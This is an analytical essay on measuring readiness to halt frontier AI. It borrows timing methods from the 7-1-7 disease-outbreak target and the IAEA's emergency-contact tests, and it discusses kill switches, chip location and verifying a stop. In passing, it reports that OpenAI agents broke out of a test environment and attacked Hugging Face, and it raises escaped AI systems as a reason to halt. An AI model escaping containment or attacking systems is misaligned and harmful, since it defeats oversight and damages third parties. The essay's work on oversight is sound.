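# Timeliness targets as readiness measures for an AI halt

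## What it means to be ready to halt AI, and why time is a candidate measure

A halt of frontier AI work is an ordered stop to specified activity, such as training new models or running existing ones, at named developers or data centres. Frontier AI means the most advanced models under development at a given time. A government might order a halt because a system has escaped its developer's control, because criminals are using a model to attack computer networks, or because it has concluded that the next generation of models is too dangerous to build. No government has stopped frontier AI work as a whole, so nobody knows how long that would take. Agencies that deal with other rare emergencies have the same problem, and some of them set timeliness targets, such as the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks. A timeliness target is the maximum time allowed between two defined events, such as detecting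 a threat and notifying the people who must respond. Governments might be able to use such targets to measure how ready they are to halt AI.

Readiness to halt AI became a practical political issue in September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period one Saturday, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Proposals for AI "kill switches" were circulating at the same time, including a bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act and the California governor's plan, which Chen described in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (2026).

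### Three things an order can stop

The first is a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the hardware for a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, which are specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a frontier run is large and happens in a known place. The order still has to define training. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate the power to restrict training from the power to restrict post-training, the adjustment of a model after its main run. An order that covers only the main run lets a developer keep improving its existing model.

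A deployed model, one that is running and answering requests, is easier to stop if it runs only on servers the developer controls, because someone can cut their power or network connection. It is much harder to stop once copies exist elsewhere, since they keep running after the developer's servers are switched off. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, but he also called doing this on a global scale almost impossible, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a few GPUs can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, and that the weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up the model) come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not easily prove it to a rival state.

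Stopping a data centre's whole workload is the bluntest option because it shuts off every chip, whether it was training a model, serving one or doing something unrelated. Barnett treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust subtler monitoring. Inspectors from a rival country can confirm that chips have no power without learning what they were computing, but the owner loses all the income from running existing models. A shutdown may not be quick, either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

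These differences matter for any measure of how quickly AI can be halted. A company could truthfully report that it took a deployed model offline in ten minutes while it continued training the successor in the same building. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a related distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. According to the paper, simple shutdown works when people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A model that hospitals depend on may fail the last condition even though it is easy to turn off.

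### The Off Switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers think the current course of AI development will likely lead to human extinction, has given the most developed account of readiness. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call it an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, and keep it halted for years or decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Technically, the authority has to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Barnett and Scher list as an unanswered legal question what powers a president could use to order a halt tomorrow. The institutional part includes a chain of command for shutting down training or deployment,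 and a way to weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from acting too late.

Being ready to halt AI involves more than having a kill switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, define kill switches as systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to ongoing harm, and point to refineries and chemical plants, where such systems are standard equipment. Some AI versions work at a very small scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, one AI agent or a company's entire account. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch has to cover an emergency stop of this general kind, then a pause lasting months to years, then a moratorium lasting years or longer. Speed matters most in the emergency. A moratorium could begin within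 the hour and still fail by collapsing after six months, which measuring the response time on the first day would not reveal.

MIRI's researchers want the infrastructure in place before anyone decides to halt, partly because building it could take years and partly because delay makes the job harder. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 GPUs today, then in two years about 1,100 could do the same work in the same time at the low estimate, and three could at the high estimate. The estimates are too far apart to be much of a forecast, but even the low one means that a measurement of halt readiness becomes outdated. A drill that reached every relevant data centre in 2026 might miss many of those that are relevant in 2028.

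Building the capacity to halt AI does not commit anyone to using it. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the off-switch is an ability to impose strenuous restrictions if the political will exists, and that having it would not shut down all AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Yet the same essay says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who holds that view has a reason to care whether stopping would work. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for tools to slow the whole field deliberately, a milder measure than a halt, and said that society may need "the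 option to buy time". Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes further and says it "seems uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology, which is too strong. The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Barnett and Scher themselves grant some risk that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but answer that careful design and shared international control would reduce it. Someone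 who thinks a halt would be a mistake might also worry that a well-rehearsed switch is more likely to be used. Some opponents of a halt plainly value the capacity for one, but it doesn't follow that all of them must.

### Having a switch and having a fast one

A readiness measure is a number meant to show, before an emergency, how well a system would perform in one. Most of the measures available for AI are capacity measures, which record whether a plan, an office or a tool exists. Barnett and colleagues grade technical interventions this way. "High" readiness means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists. Periodic inspection of data centres gets a high grade, and chips that securely report their own location get a low one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)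 scores developers' written safety policies, and gave one developer 25% for its policy on pausing development. That developer had promised to pause "when necessary" without saying what would trigger a pause or how it would carry one out. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven.

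Performance measures record what happened when someone used a mechanism, especially how fast it worked. Perez, a law professor, gives an example from outside AI of how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked stop button, as the law requires, and anyone present had permission to press it. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later. An inspector checking for a marked button would have passed the station that morning, even though the stop took more than twenty minutes, nearly all of which went by before anyone reached for the button.

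Vermeer told Hall that AI companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting down loses them business and lets competitors get ahead. A timed record of real shutdowns would show that reluctance, which a measure of capacity would miss.

A performance record is hard to get because halts are supposed to be rare, and a mechanism that nobody has used has no record. Even a first use provides little evidence. If each halt has the same unknown chance of missing its time target, and the outcomes are independent, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty successes in thirty halts lower that limit to about 10%. Frontier AI has had one government-ordered withdrawal of models, in June 2026. In Perez's account, a company acted within days of a public release, on an order that concerned access by foreign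 nationals. That differs from ordering several companies to stop training at the same time.

Perez also used two language models to code whether anyone stopped the harmful AI system in each of 1,213 incidents, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. This is closer to performance data than anything in the capacity measures. But the data don't show how long each stop took, and most of the incidents were probably far smaller than anything that would justify halting frontier work.

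One way around the shortage is to time smaller events that happen often and involve some of the same people and procedures. The other is to run drills, preferably without telling participants the date and hour in advance. Either way, the organisers first have to decide which moments to record.

### The chain from danger to a verified stop

A halt can be divided into seven events: danger emerges, someone detects it, someone notifies the people with authority, they decide, they issue an order, the activity stops, and an outside party verifies the stop.

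- Detection time runs from the moment the danger emerges until someone has adequate evidence of it.
- Notification time runs from that first adequate evidence until the evidence reaches a person or office with authority to order a halt.
- Deliberation time runs from notification until that authority decides to halt.
- Issuing time runs from the decision until the authority issues a valid order.
- Time-to-halt runs from the valid order until a stated share of the covered activity has stopped.
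- Time-to-verify runs from a reported halt until an outside party has stated confidence that the halt happened.

Decision time is the sum of notification, deliberation and issuing time; in other words, it runs from the first adequate evidence until the order goes out. The exposure to danger is then

detection time + decision time + time-to-halt.

Time-to-verify adds to the time needed to halt. It matters most when several companies or countries have agreed to stop together, since none will want to stay stopped for long without knowing that the others have stopped too.

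Splitting the total time into steps shows which step caused a delay, which a single figure for the whole emergency would not. On the escalator, the machinery caused almost none of the delay. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues studied, the delay comes after officials have concluded that they must cut the power, while they find the hardware, get through the courts and wait out the backup generators. The escalator failure calls for training people to act, and the power-cut failure calls for changes to law and engineering.

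Some of the intervals are much easier to time than others. Orders are marked with a date and hour, and servers keep logs. Investigators usually have to work out afterwards when danger emerged, if they can, and Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when AI development passes a point of no return. "Adequate evidence" is a judgement, so people who disagree about AI risk will start that clock at different times. Events can also happen out of the expected order. Perez recounts that when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which could switch off the source, traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

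Timing these intervals could make readiness to halt AI measurable only if each interval had a start and an end that two observers would record alike, and if there were enough drills or real events to supply the numbers. The times would also mean little without a figure for coverage, which is the share of the relevant chips, models or developers that the order and the measurement reach. An order that stops half the chips in five minutes leaves the other half running. Barnett and Scher's agenda already lists two related open questions: how many AI chips the authorities could not quickly locate, and how long it would take to bring the rest under different kinds of monitoring.

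## The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks

The 7-1-7 target gives a country seven days to detect a suspected outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the public health authority that has to act, and seven more days to complete a set of early response actions. Frieden, Lee and colleagues proposed it in *7-1-7*, a 2021 paper in *The Lancet*. Health ministries have since applied it to well over a thousand events. It therefore has a published record of real emergencies timed step by step, which a target for halting AI would lack at first.

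The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with capacity scores. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, health agencies built several frameworks for rating how prepared a country was. In the second edition of one widely used tool, the Joint External Evaluation, evaluators score 49 indicators from 1 to 5. Then COVID-19 overwhelmed countries that had been rated as prepared. Frieden and colleagues called the existing measurements "useful but not sufficient to predict effective response to COVID-19". They objected that the frameworks examined capacities such as laboratories and surveillance one at a time, and gave too little weight to things that are hard to score, such as leadership or quick access to money. They argued that the best measure of performance is how fast the whole system detects a threat and responds effectively. They also wanted a number that politicians would remember,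 and cited the 90-90-90 goal for HIV treatment as the model.

The day limits are based mainly on how fast countries had handled past outbreaks. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives, where Frieden's group worked, started from a study of 296 outbreaks in 2017–2019. The median outbreak in that study took eight days to detect and three to notify. The group compared those figures with typical incubation periods, and had much less evidence for setting the response limit. The limits are meant to be ambitious but achievable. They are not an estimate of how much harm each day of delay does, so nothing in particular changes between day seven and day eight.

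Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria, Uganda and four American jurisdictions piloted the target. The Alliance, a partnership of countries that use it, started in February 2023 with Resolve to Save Lives as its host. That August the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance for an "early action review", which applies 7-1-7 during an outbreak. Uganda's experience informed the guidance, according to Makerere University's *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* (2025). Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023), three WHO officials, welcomed 7-1-7 as a complement to the agency's slower reviews in a comment also titled *7-1-7*. The target is now an outcome indicator in the WHO's programme of work for 2025–2028, and the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants for preparedness, has put it in its results framework. The Alliance describes the target as a way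 of learning from each outbreak, but the WHO and the Pandemic Fund now also use it to measure performance.

### The milestones and the clocks

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, give the definitions that later studies have mostly followed. Emergence, which starts the first clock, means different things for different events:

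- For an endemic disease, one that is always present in the area, it is the date on which new cases rise above their usual rate by a predetermined amount.
- For a non-endemic disease, it is the date on which the first patient, or the first patient linked to the outbreak, began to have symptoms.
- For other events, such as a chemical poisoning, it is the date on which the threat first met the country's own criteria for a reportable event.

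Detection is the date on which anyone first records the event in any system, including a paper register. Notification is the date on which someone first reports it to a public health authority responsible for acting. The last milestone is the date on which responders have completed all of the following actions that apply to the event:

1. Begin an investigation or send out a team.
2. Analyse who is falling ill, how severely and why, and make a first risk assessment.
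3. Obtain laboratory confirmation of the cause.
4. Begin appropriate treatment and infection control in health facilities.
5. Begin public health countermeasures, such as vaccination, in the affected communities.
6. Begin communicating the risk and engaging with those communities.
7. Set up a mechanism to coordinate the response.

Most of these are actions to start, so completing the early response means that work is under way in every area. The outbreak may still be growing at that point.

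If t₀, t_d and t_n are the dates of emergence, detection and notification, and t_r1 to t_r7 are the dates of the seven actions, an event meets the full target when

- t_d − t₀ ≤ 7 days,
- t_n − t_d ≤ 1 day, and
- max(t_r1, …, t_r7) − t_n ≤ 7 days.

Because the third line takes a maximum, the slowest of the seven actions sets the response time. In the events that Bochner and colleagues reviewed, responders took their first action within a day of notification 80% of the time, but completed all seven within a week only 49% of the time. The 2021 proposal required the investigation and response to start within the one-day limit. The current definitions require only notification within that limit, so the one-day target is now easier to meet.

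Each time limit runs from the end of the previous step, and time saved on one step doesn't carry over to the next. A country meets the target if it takes seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify and seven to complete the early response, finishing on day 15. A country that detects an outbreak on day eight and completes the other steps that afternoon misses the target, even though it finishes a week sooner. Scoring each step separately is reasonable for finding the slow step, but it misleads readers who take "met the target" to mean "fast".

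The first two intervals correspond roughly to detection time and notification time in an AI halt, although detecting an outbreak requires only an entry in a register, which is a lower bar than adequate evidence of danger. The third interval covers both deciding and acting, but does not require an outside party to verify that the action worked.

### From a missed target to a repair

*Introduction to 7-1-7* (Lamorde, 2023) applies the method to an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in Mubende, Uganda. The outbreak emerged on 5 August 2022. A regional hospital monitoring unexplained fevers suspected a haemorrhagic fever on 17 September and alerted the district the same day. Responders completed the early actions on 26 September. Detection took over six weeks, notification took less than a day, and the response took nine days, two more than the target allows.

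The next step is to ask what caused each delay. Lamorde, who directs the Alliance, reports that community surveillance was worn out after COVID-19 and missed an unusual cluster of deaths, while staff at private clinics didn't know the case definitions that should have made them suspicious. During the response, money for contact tracing arrived late and the isolation unit had no sanitation. Some remedies could start at once, such as finding a better building and partners with funds available, but training private clinics across the country could not.

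Under the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit*, the people who first investigate an outbreak record the dates, a short account of what happened, the bottlenecks and the proposed fixes. A central team checks the entries and puts them into a spreadsheet that calculates the intervals and lists each corrective action, its current status and the authority responsible for it. The team then takes the results to a meeting of people who can act on them, either during the outbreak or at a monthly or annual review, and writes a synthesis before the next round of national planning. In Nigeria, response teams must supply the data two days and again seven days after they deploy, early enough to adjust their response. The toolkit advises keeping reviews non-punitive, since staff who expect blame have a reason to misreport the dates.

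Some of the fixes were simple. In Thailand, a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp went undetected for too long because aid workers were using the wrong channel to reach local health staff. Officials responded with a new data-sharing protocol. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Widespread adoption of 7-1-7 in Uganda leads to rapid improvement* describes a measles outbreak in Kasese district in early 2024, in which the response teams lacked fuel, vehicles and ready access to vaccines. The district then adopted a protocol for releasing health funds quickly. In Nigeria, a standing fund for outbreak investigations had already cut the median response time from six days to two, according to a study cited by Bochner and colleagues.

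The lists of bottlenecks deserve more caution than these stories suggest. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, counted 542 bottlenecks that staff in Liberia had recorded, and 331 of them came from steps that had met their target. Only one kind of bottleneck, low community knowledge or trust as a barrier to detection, was significantly more common when a target was missed (22% against 9%). With dozens of categories to compare, that one difference could easily be due to chance. Staff seem to have listed the difficulties they ran into, which is useful, but those difficulties did not necessarily cause the delays.

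The timing exercise mostly found problems that were already known. Bochner and colleagues matched 248 of 291 bottlenecks and enablers (an enabler is something that sped up a step) to an existing indicator in the Joint External Evaluation. The 40 that had no indicator included missing mobile coverage, armed conflict and public distrust. The timing mainly added evidence about which of the known weaknesses had mattered in real outbreaks, which is still useful to a ministry that can't improve on all 49 indicators at once.

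### What countries have scored

Bochner and colleagues worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to reconstruct the timelines of 41 events from 2018 to 2022. The median times were six days to detect an event, less than a day to notify and eight days to complete the early response. The slowest detection took 157 days. Only 11 events (27%) met all three targets. The sample isn't random, because officials chose events that represented the risks their countries faced and had usable records. When the date of an action was missing, the researchers used the latest response date available, which can only make a response look faster than it was.

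Uganda later assessed 42 events, 13 of them during the response, according to Makerere University. The largest study comes from Thailand, which trained staff in all 13 of its health regions and applied the target to everything on its national list of health threats. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. It reports that 85% met the detection target, 73% the notification target and 83% the response target, and that half met all three. Two-thirds of these events were single cases, so many were not outbreaks in the ordinary sense. Watakulsin and colleagues credit the fast responses to a 2015 law requiring a disease control unit in every district, and to decades of earlier investment.

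In Liberia, Jetoh and colleagues found that 43% of 134 events met all three targets. Notification was almost perfect, but the response was weak, mostly because of problems with money, transport and supplies. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026) covers only 18 outbreaks in South Sudan, where approving the money for a response sometimes took two weeks.

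| Study | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Responded within 7 days | Three rates multiplied | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 22 of 41 (54%) | 29 of 41 (71%) | 20 of 41 (49%) | 19% | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,109 of 1,299 (85%) | 903 of 1,241 (73%) | 718 of 860 (83%) | 52% | 410 of 827 (50%) |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia | 97 of 134 (72%) | 131 of 134 (98%) | 79 of 134 (59%) | 42% | 58 of 134 (43%) |
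| Lako and colleagues, South Sudan | 8 of 16 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 25% | 4 of 9 (44%) |

### The arithmetic of a joint target

A country can do fairly well on every step and still fail the full target most of the time. If missing one target doesn't change an event's chance of missing the others, the share of events that meet all three is the product of the three rates. For Thailand that is 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83, or about 52%, close to the 50% that Watakulsin and colleagues observed. Thailand's misses seem to be spread across events, with late detection in one and late notification in another.

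If the three targets were met independently, about 19% of events in the five-country study (0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49) would be expected to meet all three. The observed share was 27%, or 11 of the 41 events, compared with the seven or eight expected. This suggests that misses cluster in the same events, although the sample is too small to be sure. If the misses had clustered completely, the joint rate would have equalled the lowest single rate, 49%.

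Part of the clustering comes from mixing diseases. Six of the 11 viral haemorrhagic fever outbreaks met all three targets, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease did. Multiplying the success rates for the three targets within each disease group and adding up the results predicts about 8.8 full successes, compared with 7.6 for the pooled data. Disease type therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rest could be chance, or could reflect places where detection, notification and response are all slow, such as a remote district with no laboratory or fuel.

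Clustered misses point to particular places or diseases that need help with every step, while scattered misses mean that no single repair will raise the joint score much. Adding steps also lowers the joint score, even if performance on each step stays the same. A country that meets each of three independent targets 90% of the time will meet all three 73% of the time. The chain for halting AI has six intervals, so the same rate on each would give a joint score of 53%. A joint score is therefore hard to interpret without the separate rates.

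### Missing dates and missing outbreaks

The percentages for Thailand all have different denominators. Staff had the dates to calculate a detection time for 1,299 of the 1,435 events, a notification time for 1,241 and a response time for only 860. They had all the necessary dates for 827 events, of which 410, or about half, met the target. Nobody knows how many of the other 608 met it, so the true figure for all events could be anywhere from 29%, if none did, to 71%, if all did. It is probably well inside that range, but the range is wide for the biggest dataset available.

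The study's abstract says that no hotel event met the full target, but its detailed results list one that did. Either result depends on only seven of the 39 hotel events, because the rest lacked complete dates.

Missing dates are unlikely to be random. Data staff in Thailand had to search several sets of reports and telephone local offices to fill the gaps, and a confused response probably leaves worse records than a smooth one. The bias is clear in Liberia, where 134 of 138 events had timing data. The other four were left out mainly because of severe laboratory delays, as there were no reagents for mpox tests and yellow fever samples had to go abroad. Counting all four as failures lowers the joint score only from 43% to 42%, but the omission removed some of the slowest events. The problem could be much larger in Cambodia, where *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* had timing data for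 just 58 of 134 events.

Adopting the target seems to improve record-keeping. Lako and colleagues found at least some timing data for nine of the 25 outbreaks (36%) that South Sudan identified between 2013 and July 2023, before it had fully adopted the target, and for all nine that it identified in the two years afterwards. Complete dates existed for two of the earlier outbreaks and seven of the later ones. Of those, one earlier outbreak and three later ones met all three targets, but these are too few cases to show whether South Sudan got faster.

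A worse problem is that undetected outbreaks never enter the data. Suppose a country has ten outbreaks and its health ministry detects six, five of them within a week. Its detection score is five out of six, or 83%, although it caught only half of the ten outbreaks in time. Now suppose better surveillance lets the ministry find the other four, each in the third week. The score falls to 50%, even though the ministry now knows about every outbreak and hasn't become slower at detecting any of them. A ministry that looked only at the score would conclude that the new surveillance had made detection worse.

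The timing data can't show coverage, the share of all outbreaks that the system detects. South Sudan identified about two outbreaks a year before adopting 7-1-7 and more than four a year afterwards, perhaps because there were more outbreaks or because officials got better at recognising them. Any record of AI emergencies that includes only the ones somebody noticed will have the same gap.

### When did it start, and is seven days the right limit?

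Notification usually leaves a record at the time, but the date of emergence almost never does because nobody yet knows there is an outbreak. Investigators work out that date afterwards by asking patients when they fell ill and tracing infections back, and they may revise it as they learn more. Finding an earlier patient makes the detection time longer, so a thorough investigation can turn a pass into a fail. In the Mubende case, Lamorde gives the detection time as 46 days, but the two dates shown are 43 days apart. The figures would agree if the outbreak had started on 2 August. Someone may have revised the start date and updated only one of the two numbers, or it may just be a slip.

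For endemic diseases, an outbreak's start date depends on the choice of baseline and of how large an increase counts as an outbreak. Public health staff told Watakulsin and colleagues that the manual didn't distinguish clearly enough between endemic and non-endemic events. One asked whether the detection date for a cluster of patients should be the day of the first symptoms or the day of the hospital visit. Under the standard definitions, either day counts only if someone recorded the event that day. Bochner and colleagues planned to test how closely different assessors agree on the dates, and that test should come before anyone compares countries.

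Whether a response meets the seven-day detection target can depend on the start date chosen. In May 2026 Uganda found cases of Bundibugyo virus disease, another form of Ebola, linked to an outbreak across the border in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, counted from 8 May, when the first confirmed case crossed into Uganda. A community leader raised the alarm on 14 May, so the detection time was six days. The usual definition for a non-endemic disease would count from the first linked patient's symptoms, which could have put the start in Congo, before 8 May. If the start had been two days earlier, Uganda would have missed the target. Counting from the border crossing is fair for judging Uganda's own system, because Ugandan officials couldn't detect a case that hadn't arrived,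 but the six days then don't measure how long the outbreak had been running.

The third objection is that the same time limits apply to very different diseases. In the five-country study, the median time to detection was one day for food- and waterborne outbreaks and 38 days for diseases spread by insects and other carriers. Thailand's poor results in hotels came mostly from Legionnaires' disease, a type of pneumonia. Doctors tend to test for it only after ruling out more common causes, and by then the tourist may have gone home. For the most dangerous diseases, Thai law requires staff to report cases within three hours and start investigating within twelve. A report made after twenty hours would miss that legal deadline but still meet the one-day target.

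Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis fits the target especially badly. Thai staff count detection from the first diagnosis of tuberculosis, but notify the authorities only after a laboratory culture has confirmed the drug resistance, which takes three to twelve weeks. The notification therefore looks extremely late even when everyone acts promptly. Watakulsin and colleagues suggest measuring notification time from the culture result. That would be fairer to the staff who notify, but neither the detection nor the notification interval would then include the weeks of laboratory work. A better laboratory test, the improvement that would help most, would no longer affect the score.

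The Alliance replies that it chose a single target to keep the assessment simple and focused on the whole system. It recommends the target only for infectious diseases, and suggests breaking results down by disease where more detail would help. For the few diseases that a country can rarely detect within seven days, it says the aim is to get faster, even if the country never meets the limit.

That answer works well for a ministry reviewing its own outbreaks, but less well for a funder comparing countries or years, because differences in the mix of diseases affect the score. Liberia's joint rate rose from 36% in the second half of 2024 to 50% in the first half of 2025. But Jetoh and colleagues found no statistically significant change, and 50 of the 60 events in the later period were mpox, for which responses tend to finish sooner. Anyone using 7-1-7 as a scorecard should at least compare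 results for similar diseases.

### Does meeting the target make outbreaks smaller?

Faster responses should lead to smaller outbreaks because infections multiply, so responders who start earlier have fewer patients to find. If Uganda had met the detection target in 2022, it would have known about the Sudan virus outbreak by 12 August, 36 days before it did. If cases were doubling every two weeks, for example, the number of new cases would have grown roughly sixfold in those 36 days. The real growth rate may have been quite different, and the effect of earlier detection on this outbreak can't be tested.

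The Mubende case also shows that the number of targets met is a poor measure of delay. Uganda met one target out of three. The whole sequence took 52 days, and 43 of them passed before anyone recognised the outbreak. Finishing the response two days sooner would have raised the score to two out of three but shortened the sequence by only about 4%. Detecting the outbreak in three weeks instead of six would have saved far more time without changing the score, so anyone trying to protect people in Mubende should have worked on detection first.

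Uganda's response to its 2026 outbreak is the most encouraging evidence so far. Notification took less than a day, responders completed the early actions two days later, and officials appointed an incident commander within three hours of laboratory confirmation. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, only five of them infected inside the country. Kayiwa and colleagues suggest that speed reduced transmission of the virus, which has no licensed vaccine or treatment.

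They may well be right, but one outbreak can't establish it. Uganda also had a ready 84-bed treatment unit, stockpiled supplies and nearly two decades of experience with related viruses, and any of these could have limited the spread whether or not the targets were met. Advance word of suspected cases in Congo helped as well. Comparing 2026 with 2022 doesn't resolve the question, because the viruses differed, most of the later cases were imported, and the two reviews started the clock differently. Kayiwa and colleagues also held their review in the eighth week, although the WHO recommends the first or second, and they acknowledge that participants may have given flattering accounts.

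In 2023, Bochner and colleagues listed comparing response times with illness and deaths as future work. The Thai, Liberian and South Sudanese studies published in 2026 report how quickly officials acted, but don't test whether faster action led to smaller outbreaks. So there is decent evidence that performance against the target can be measured and that the target helps officials find things to fix, and some evidence that particular fixes save time. The claim that saving time reduces cases still depends mostly on general reasoning about how epidemics spread.

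Researchers could probably test it now with Thailand's database, which records the number of patients and deaths for each event alongside the dates. Of the events, 485 involved more than one case. Researchers could compare fast and slow responses to the same disease in similar places. They would have to account for officials hurrying when an outbreak already looks serious, which could make fast responses appear to go with larger outbreaks.

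## The IAEA's timed tests of emergency contact points

Outbreaks happen often enough for health ministries to time real ones, but nuclear accidents that spread radioactive material across a border are so rare that a country could wait decades for its first measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites, therefore sends test alerts to the emergency contacts that governments have registered and times the replies. The simplest of these tests are called ConvEx-1, from "Convention Exercise". They cover only the short time between sending a warning and someone acknowledging it, but a government could copy them for AI developers at little cost.

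### A duty to notify "forthwith"

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It requires a state that has an accident that could release significant radiation across a border to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any countries that may be affected. The first notice must say what happened, when and where; details can follow.

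The treaty sets no number of hours for "forthwith", and it is also unclear when the time starts. According to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001), officials from these authorities, the national bodies responsible for carrying out the treaty, noted in Vienna that each state uses its own judgement, with due diligence, to determine what counts as an accident. The government that makes this judgement is also the one that has to send the notice on time. It could take a day to conclude that it had a notifiable accident, send the notice ten minutes later and argue that it had complied. Deciding whether there is "adequate evidence" of danger from AI is a judgement of the same kind.

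Under Article 7 of the treaty, the contact points for sending and receiving notices "shall be available continuously", and governments must report changes promptly. The IAEA can check whether a contact point is available at any time, but nobody can test the duty to notify "forthwith" without an accident.

The IAEA turned these duties into procedures in a manual called ENATOM, which it revised heavily in 2000. The manual set out what the agency expected of governments, but following it was voluntary. The 2019 edition of a newer operations manual still defines the exercises, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). A contact point that misses a response time in a test therefore breaks no treaty deadline, although one that never answers is hard to reconcile with Article 7.

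### A ConvEx-1 test, step by step

The test involves two kinds of national office. A warning point receives alerts at any hour, and a competent authority has the expertise and the responsibility to deal with them. Some states put both in one place. The IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020) gives the outline of a ConvEx-1 test, which runs roughly as follows:

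1. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna sends a test alert to the registered contact points.
2. Someone on duty at each contact point sees the alert and gets in touch with the Centre.
3. The Centre checks whether contact came within the time allowed.
4. The Centre and the contact point also confirm that the registered details for the official channels are correct.

The main channel for emergency information is now the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website that the IAEA runs around the clock. It has a separate site for exercises. By 2001, users of an earlier IAEA emergency site had noticed that a website doesn't alert people who aren't looking at it, and they asked for a feature that would notify the authorities when something new appeared. The IAEA has since built a version of USIE for mobile phones and planned to launch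 it in 2026.

The time limit is less clear. In 2001 the competent authorities recommended that a warning point reply immediately to a ConvEx-1a test, one of the variants. The IAEA's 2020 description refers only to a set time frame, and its *Countering Nuclear Misinformation and Maintaining Public Trust* (2025) says that the tests measure response times but also gives no limit in minutes. Readers therefore can't tell whether passing the test requires a fast reply.

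A reply to the alert also leaves open whether the warning has reached anyone who can use it. The 2001 meeting suggested using another exercise, ConvEx-2a, to check the next link. The warning point would contact the competent authority and include the time of that contact in its reply to Vienna. If the IAEA sends the alert at time t₀, the warning point replies at t_w and the competent authority hears of it at t_c, the two tests measure

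- t_w − t₀, the time to get an answer from the duty desk, and
- t_c − t₀, the time to reach the responsible authority.

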